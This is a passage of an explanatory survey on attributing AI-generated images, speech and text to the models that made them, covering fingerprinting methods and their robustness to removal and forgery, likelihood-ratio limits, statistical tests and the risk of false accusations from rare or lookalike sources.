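| 6 StyleGAN2 checkpoints | 16.7% | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

In older methods, greater robustness came with lower accuracy. On the 12 generators, a neural-network classifier correctly identified the source of 98.4% of unaltered images, but an attacker with full access could remove the trace every time. A version of *ManiFPT* that works directly on pixels held up very well under mild compression, noise, blur and resizing. However, it was right for only 64.2% of unaltered images, and an attacker with full access could still remove the trace 95.4% of the time.

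SPRINT can also check a claim that an image came from a particular model. The researchers trained it on one StyleGAN2 checkpoint at a time and set the threshold to accept about 95% of that checkpoint's images. SPRINT wrongly accepted only 2.2% of images from the other five checkpoints, although it had never trained on them. This could help an auditor check whether a company has quietly replaced an approved model with a cheaper one.

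All of this depends on the secret. Yao and Juarez measured what happens when an attacker learns some of the 32 positions:

| Positions leaked | Removal | Forgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| 24 | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| 32 | 68.9% | 36.9% |

A small leak does little harm, but a full leak leaves SPRINT about as vulnerable to removal as many of the older methods. None of the attacks involved sending altered images to the examiner's program and learning from its answers. A public attribution website would allow this, so these results don't show that SPRINT would be safe there.

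The tests of SPRINT covered only small pictures of faces, and the examiner must be able to generate training images with every candidate. The ordinary edits were mild, so it isn't clear how well SPRINT would work after the compression and cropping that caused problems for SpCon. Secrecy is also a drawback, because a company that SPRINT identifies as the source can't repeat the test without learning the secret. A trusted third party could repeat it instead.

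### Items made by several generators

So far each item has had one true source, even if someone altered it later. But many pictures pass through several generators and may have no single source. Tan and colleagues studied this with three face-editing tools: StyleMapGAN (a GAN), DiffSwap (which uses diffusion) and FacePartsSwap (which uses a 3D model of the face). They used the tools to replace the nose, eyes, mouth and eyebrows of each face one after another, in random order. Every finished picture had been through all three tools, one of them twice.

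Later edits often hid the traces of earlier ones. StyleMapGAN was the clearest case, because it regenerates the whole picture even when it changes only one feature. Its images had very similar frequency spectra whichever tools had been used before it. A method that attributes such a picture to a single generator is therefore likely to identify the last one used. Similarly, a final GAN hid the vocoder's traces in some of the synthetic speech described earlier.

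Tan and colleagues trained a program to list the tools used on a picture in the order they were used. It got the whole sequence right 76.0% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing among the 19 possible sequences if all were equally common. The program learned from pictures at intermediate stages, which an examiner rarely has. When the researchers used only the final picture, accuracy fell to 64.5%.

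That is still far above chance, so the earlier tools must leave some evidence. But the task was easier than a real case, because there were only three tools and all of them had been used on every picture. The program only had to work out their order and which one had been used twice. An examiner usually doesn't know how many generators were involved, or whether they are on any list.

When one model paraphrases another's text, which one counts as the author depends on why someone is asking. Tripto and colleagues argue that the original author should keep the credit when the ideas matter most, as in a plagiarism case. When the question is which system produced the wording, they would name the paraphraser if the changes are substantial. They also consider shared authorship, which may suit cases where someone uses a language model as an ordinary writing aid. If a student writes an essay and asks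 ChatGPT to rephrase it, a classifier may correctly identify ChatGPT as the source of the wording, but a teacher couldn't tell from that result who came up with the argument.

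## What can a single item prove about its source?

A single item can make one source thousands of times more likely than another but can almost never prove which generator made it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the candidate sources differ and how long the item is. A well-known argument that attribution can be impossible even with unlimited text leaves out how often a model produces each text. In practice, the bigger risks are rare sources and sources missing from the list of candidates.

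### The best possible accuracy

Suppose an item came from one of two equally likely sources, P and Q. An examiner who knew how probable the item was under each source would do best by naming the source that makes it more probable. For example, suppose two chatbots start every reply with one of three words (the probabilities are invented):

| First word | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
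| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Here | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The examiner should answer P for "Certainly" and Q for "Here". "Sure" is equally likely to come from either, so suppose the examiner answers P for that too. The examiner then correctly identifies 80% of P's replies and 50% of Q's, or 65% on average. No method that uses only the first word can do better.

The general formula is

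best accuracy = (1 + TV(P, Q)) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

and the sum runs over all possible items. TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one group of items. Here the gap is largest for "Certainly", at 0.3, which gives 65%. If TV is 0, the examiner can only guess. If it is 1, the two sources have no possible item in common and the examiner is always right.

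In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives this limit for telling human from machine text and points out that a better classifier can't exceed it. More evidence, such as a longer text, can raise the limit.

A single item proves its source only if no other source could have produced it. A language model usually gives even a very odd continuation some probability, so another model could in principle have written the same passage, and so could a person. Ruling a source out can be easier. For example, a second-order Markov chain produces only three-word runs that appear in its source text, so a single run missing from that text rules out the chain.

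### How evidence adds up

The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable a text is under P than under Q. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

log [P(x) / Q(x)] = Σ log [p(xₜ | earlier tokens) / q(xₜ | earlier tokens)]

Each probability in this sum takes the earlier tokens into account, so the sum doesn't treat words as independent, unlike the earlier example with "the" and "overall". *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which no other test catches more of P's texts at the same false-positive rate.

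Suppose P wrote the text and each token adds 0.02 nats on average (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). One token is almost worthless. Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies to detection, says that TV is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With D = 0.02, TV is at most 0.1, so the best accuracy from one token is at most 55%. Over 500 tokens, though, the expected total is 10 nats, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000:

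| Tokens | Expected log-ratio | Typical odds for the true source | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 76% |
| 100 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 500 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 485 million to 1 | 99.9% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the log-ratio as normally distributed, with a variance of twice its mean. At 500 tokens the standard deviation is then about 4.5 nats, so the log-ratio falls below zero for around 1.3% of P's texts, wrongly pointing to Q. An examiner can therefore be wrong far more often than once in 22,000 cases, even though the typical odds are 22,000 to 1.

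Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) applied the same reasoning to detection in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of machine texts that the best test misses falls roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of tokens and D is the divergence between the model's text and human text. They concluded that better language models are harder to detect because their D is smaller.

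All these figures assume the examiner has the right probabilities for each source. But a model's probabilities depend on its version, prompt and sampling settings, and an examiner with only a text rarely knows any of these. Most attribution programs produce a score instead of these probabilities. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), every existing method for checking a text's author needs a separate calibration step before its score can count as a likelihood ratio.

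Testing also limits how large a ratio an examiner can defend. A method that makes no false attributions on 1,000 comparable items could still falsely attribute about 0.3% of such items in general. If it also catches 98% of a generator's items, the test results support a ratio of about 330 to 1. When a program reports 22,000 to 1, the excess comes from its model of the sources rather than from test results.

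### A test for one text

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, built a test on this view. It needs no classifier, because it uses the candidate models' own probabilities. For each candidate A, it calculates the average surprise per token,

−(1/N) Σ log p_A(yₙ | earlier tokens)

and picks the candidate with the lowest value, which is the one that makes the text most probable.

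Both kinds of error provably fall exponentially as the text gets longer, if the candidates' predictions differ by some minimum amount on average. The upper bound on these errors grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, so a modest amount of extra text makes up for a much longer list of candidates.

They tried the test on 300-token texts by four open models. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of human-written news articles and Wikipedia passages. For each model, "missed" is the share of its own texts that the test attributed to another model, and "falsely named" is the share of the other models' texts that the test attributed to it.

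| Model | Missed, news | Missed, Wikipedia | Falsely named, news | Falsely named, Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon 7B | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Llama 3's resemblance to Llama 2, which Radvand and colleagues blame for the Llama 3 errors, can't fully explain them. The only news texts the test missed were Llama 3's, yet the test wrongly named Falcon as often as Llama 2. It must therefore have attributed some of the Llama 3 texts to Falcon, which belongs to a different family.

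These are good results for such short texts, but the conditions were favourable. The true source was always among the candidates, and the examiner could run all of them. The prompt was also the opening of the text, whereas in a real case it is usually an instruction the examiner never sees.

A second version of the test needs only one candidate model. It compares the text's surprise under model A with the surprise expected if A had written it. If the expected value is 2.0 nats per token and the examiner allows a difference of 0.2, a text that averages 2.1 nats passes and one that averages 2.9 fails. With false positives limited to 1%, this version identified at least 90% of a model's texts in eight of nine combinations of model and subject, and 72% in the ninth, Qwen on Wikipedia passages.

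However, the results of that experiment don't show that this version can pick out one language model from among others, because humans wrote all the texts from other sources. Text from a model closely related to A might be no more surprising under A than A's own text, a case the proof excludes by assuming a minimum gap. The experiment also used a one-sided rule that accepts any text below a certain level of surprise, so predictable prose from a different model could pass.

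*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a different test, for signs of one model's training run. Examples from late in training influence a model more than earlier ones, so its texts should overlap more with the late examples. If the training order was random, an unrelated text should show no such trend. The test doesn't require modeling any other source, but the examiner needs the training data in its original order, which few developers publish.

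### A test for many samples

An examiner sometimes has a whole collection of items, such as code submissions, and wants to know whether most of them came from one model. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, built a tool called Anubis for this. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how probable each sample is under the suspected model.
2. Sort the samples into buckets, each covering a factor of two in probability. One bucket might hold samples with probabilities between 1/8 and 1/4, and the next those between 1/16 and 1/8.
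3. Generate the same number of new samples from the suspected model and sort them in the same way.
4. Compare how the two sets are spread across the buckets.
5. Within each bucket, compare how often identical samples occur in the two sets.
6. Accept the model as the source only if both comparisons find a close enough match.

The fifth step is needed because two models can fill the buckets equally while writing different programs. Suppose two solutions are equally probable under the suspected model, so they go in the same bucket. If the suspected model writes the first solution 20 times and never writes the second, while the disputed set has the reverse, only the fifth step detects the difference.

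Canonne and colleagues had three small code models write 2,000 solutions to each of 164 short Python problems, then mixed solutions from different models in varying proportions. The AUC for telling two kinds of sets apart stayed above 0.9 when their shares of samples from the suspected model differed by at least 70 percentage points, such as at most 20% in one and at least 90% in the other. Sets with closer shares were harder to tell apart.

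Anubis can use how often a source repeats itself, which examiners can't measure from a single item. This evidence is hard to collect because few examiners will have 2,000 answers to the same problem, and long texts almost never repeat word for word. The tool also needs the suspected model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

### Is attribution impossible in principle?

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) argues that attribution can fail even with unlimited text. The paper uses a framework that E. M. Gold introduced in 1967 to study how anyone could learn a language from examples alone.

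In Gold's framework, a language is a set of strings. The learner sees an endless list of strings from one language, and every string in the language appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if the guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again, whatever order the strings come in. This is called identification in the limit. Cebrian and colleagues treat a language model as the set of strings it can produce and consider four cases:

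| Candidates | What defines a candidate | Can the examiner always succeed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinitely many | possible strings | no, for some collections |
| Infinitely many | strings and their probabilities | no, for some collections |
| Finitely many | possible strings | yes |
| Finitely many | strings and their probabilities | no, for some collections |

In the first case, the candidates might be one model that can write the letter x any number of times and a series of limited models that can write it at most once, at most twice, and so on. If the longest string so far has 50 x's, the model with a limit of 50 could have written everything so far, and so could the unlimited one. An examiner who always picks the smallest model that fits will never settle on an answer if the source is the unlimited model. But an examiner who picks the unlimited model may be wrong, because the source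 could be a limited one. The same problem arises in the second case.

Cebrian and colleagues say that fine-tuning creates such a series, because anyone can fine-tune a model to produce only a particular finite set of strings. But ordinary fine-tuning makes some strings more probable without making all the others impossible.

The third case succeeds because, with a finite list of candidates, the examiner can wait for strings that rule some of them out. Suppose model A can write only "yes" and "no", while model B can also write "maybe". The examiner should name A until "maybe" appears, and B from then on. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) credits Gold with the result that any finite collection of languages is identifiable in the limit. The candidates must have different sets of possible strings, which may not be true of two language models that can both write almost anything.

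The fourth case is the new result, in which Cebrian and colleagues construct two sources that can both write x, xx, xxx and so on without limit. The first produces a string of odd length half the time, and the second does so five times in six. In their proof, an adversary lists every string once, in order of length. The list is the same for both sources, so no examiner can tell which one it came from.

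The proof is correct, but it works by hiding the difference between the sources. If the strings are random draws, the first source produces an odd-length string with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 5/6. The total variation distance between the sources is 5/6 − 1/2 = 1/3, so an examiner who sees a single string can be right two times in three. After 100 strings, the examiner would expect about 50 of odd length from the first source and 83 from the second. A cutoff of 67 would give the wrong answer less than once in 1,000 cases.

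Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples would reveal the difference. But they call unlimited data the best case for the examiner and infer that attribution must also fail with less data. That doesn't follow, because in this example 100 random strings are more useful than their endless list, which doesn't show how often each string is produced.

*Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) proves that an algorithm given independent random samples can settle on exactly the right distribution with probability 1. This holds even with infinitely many candidate distributions, provided they meet a technical condition, and a similar result holds for many Markov chains. The thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* discusses an older result of this kind by Horning, for grammars that choose their rules at random, much as SCIgen does. None of these results establishes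 how many samples are enough, so they are little help with a single item.

Someone could realistically act like the adversary in the proof by generating many texts and publishing only the one that looks least like its source. This selection is a serious problem for short texts but much less so for long ones. In the earlier example with 500 tokens, the least typical of 1,000 texts would favour the wrong source by roughly 90 to 1. With 5,000 tokens, even the least typical text would strongly favour the right source.

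Cebrian and colleagues also argue that there are too many candidate sources. As of January 2025 they counted 359 language models and 112 datasets. Fine-tuning each open model on any one dataset would give over 30,000 possible variants, and the number had been doubling about every six months. Most of these variants are hypothetical, and a large number of candidates doesn't by itself rule out identifying the source. If every candidate differed from the true source by 0.02 nats per token, about 500 extra tokens would make up for a list 30,000 times as long.

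Close variants of a model are harder to tell apart because they differ much less. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models by their most likely next tokens after 250 fixed prompts. For five distilled models with a known base model, the method ranked the right base among the top two of 33 candidates every time, but first only once. With the true base removed from the list, it chose another model from the same developer in all five cases. An examiner with a single text has far less evidence than the responses to 250 prompts provide.

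### Rare sources and false accusations

Suppose a method correctly attributes 98% of one generator's items to it, but also wrongly attributes 1% of all other items to it. If that generator made 1% of a set of 10,000 items, the method identifies 98 of its 100 items and wrongly attributes 99 of the other 9,900 to it. Only about half of the method's attributions to that generator (98 of 197) are correct.

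The same method gives very different results when the generator is more or less common:

| Share of items from the generator | Correct verdicts per 10,000 items | False verdicts per 10,000 items | Chance that a verdict is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1% | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 10% | 980 | 90 | 92% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 50 | 99% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

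odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

A positive verdict has a likelihood ratio of 98% / 1% = 98. If the generator made 1% of the items, the odds that it made a given item are 1 to 99 before the test and 98 to 99 after a positive verdict. If the examiner could justify a likelihood ratio of 22,000, the odds after the test would be about 222 to 1.

An examiner rarely knows how common each generator is among the items that might have ended up in dispute. The odds before the test may also depend on other evidence, such as which models a suspect could use. Examiners therefore have good reason to report the likelihood ratio or the error rates and let whoever has the rest of the evidence estimate those odds.

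The 1% figure can also mislead, because false attributions tend to come from particular generators. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) reports that a program attributed 99.70% of the clips from one unfamiliar speech system, Veena, to a single known source. Livne and colleagues' image classifier was similarly confident about DALL·E 3.

Suppose a lookalike of this kind made 2% of the items and the method always attributes its items to the generator that made 1%. Among 10,000 items, the method would give 98 correct verdicts, 200 false ones on the lookalike's items and 97 false ones on items from other sources. The lookalike lowers the chance that a verdict is right from about 50% to about 25%. A test that leaves out the lookalike wouldn't reveal the problem.

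### What a finding should say

A finding should list the candidates, because a closed-set test supports only the claim that model A fits better than the other seven models considered, not that model A wrote the text.

It should also give the error rate on comparable material, meaning items of similar length, subject, language and editing. Schnell cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-written. By contrast, Jiang, Hao, Fauss and Li built and tested detectors on essays from one standardised exam, and reported almost perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. An examiner cannot infer from either result how often a different program would be wrong about a news article.

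Finally, the examiner must be free to answer "unknown". *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* describes one way to do this, conformal prediction, in which a program returns a set of possible sources instead of a single name. Researchers use texts of known origin to decide how large the sets must be to include the true source about 95% of the time. The program names a source for a new text only if the set contains exactly one, and gives no verdict if the set is empty or contains several.

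The paper also reports the share of all texts that the program attributes to a single, wrong source. This share is more informative than accuracy alone when a mistake could lead to an accusation. The 95% figure applies only to texts like those used to set up the program, so the researchers separately tested it on five generators not used in its development.

A finding might read: "Of the eight models we considered, model A fits this article best. On unedited news articles of similar length, our method identified A as the source of 98% of A's articles and 1% of the other seven models' articles. We have not tested it on edited articles or on newer models, and a newer model could be the source." If someone had a motive to forge A's trace, the finding should include that too.

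Even a correct attribution doesn't show who used the model or whether they broke a rule. Schnell treats these as separate steps, each needing its own evidence. Drafts, notes and an interview with the writer can supply some of that evidence. Radvand and colleagues describe a New York case in which a university found a student guilty of misconduct after Turnitin, a commercial detector, gave a score of 100%. A court annulled the finding because the university failed to consider contrary evidence or give the student a meaningful chance to respond.
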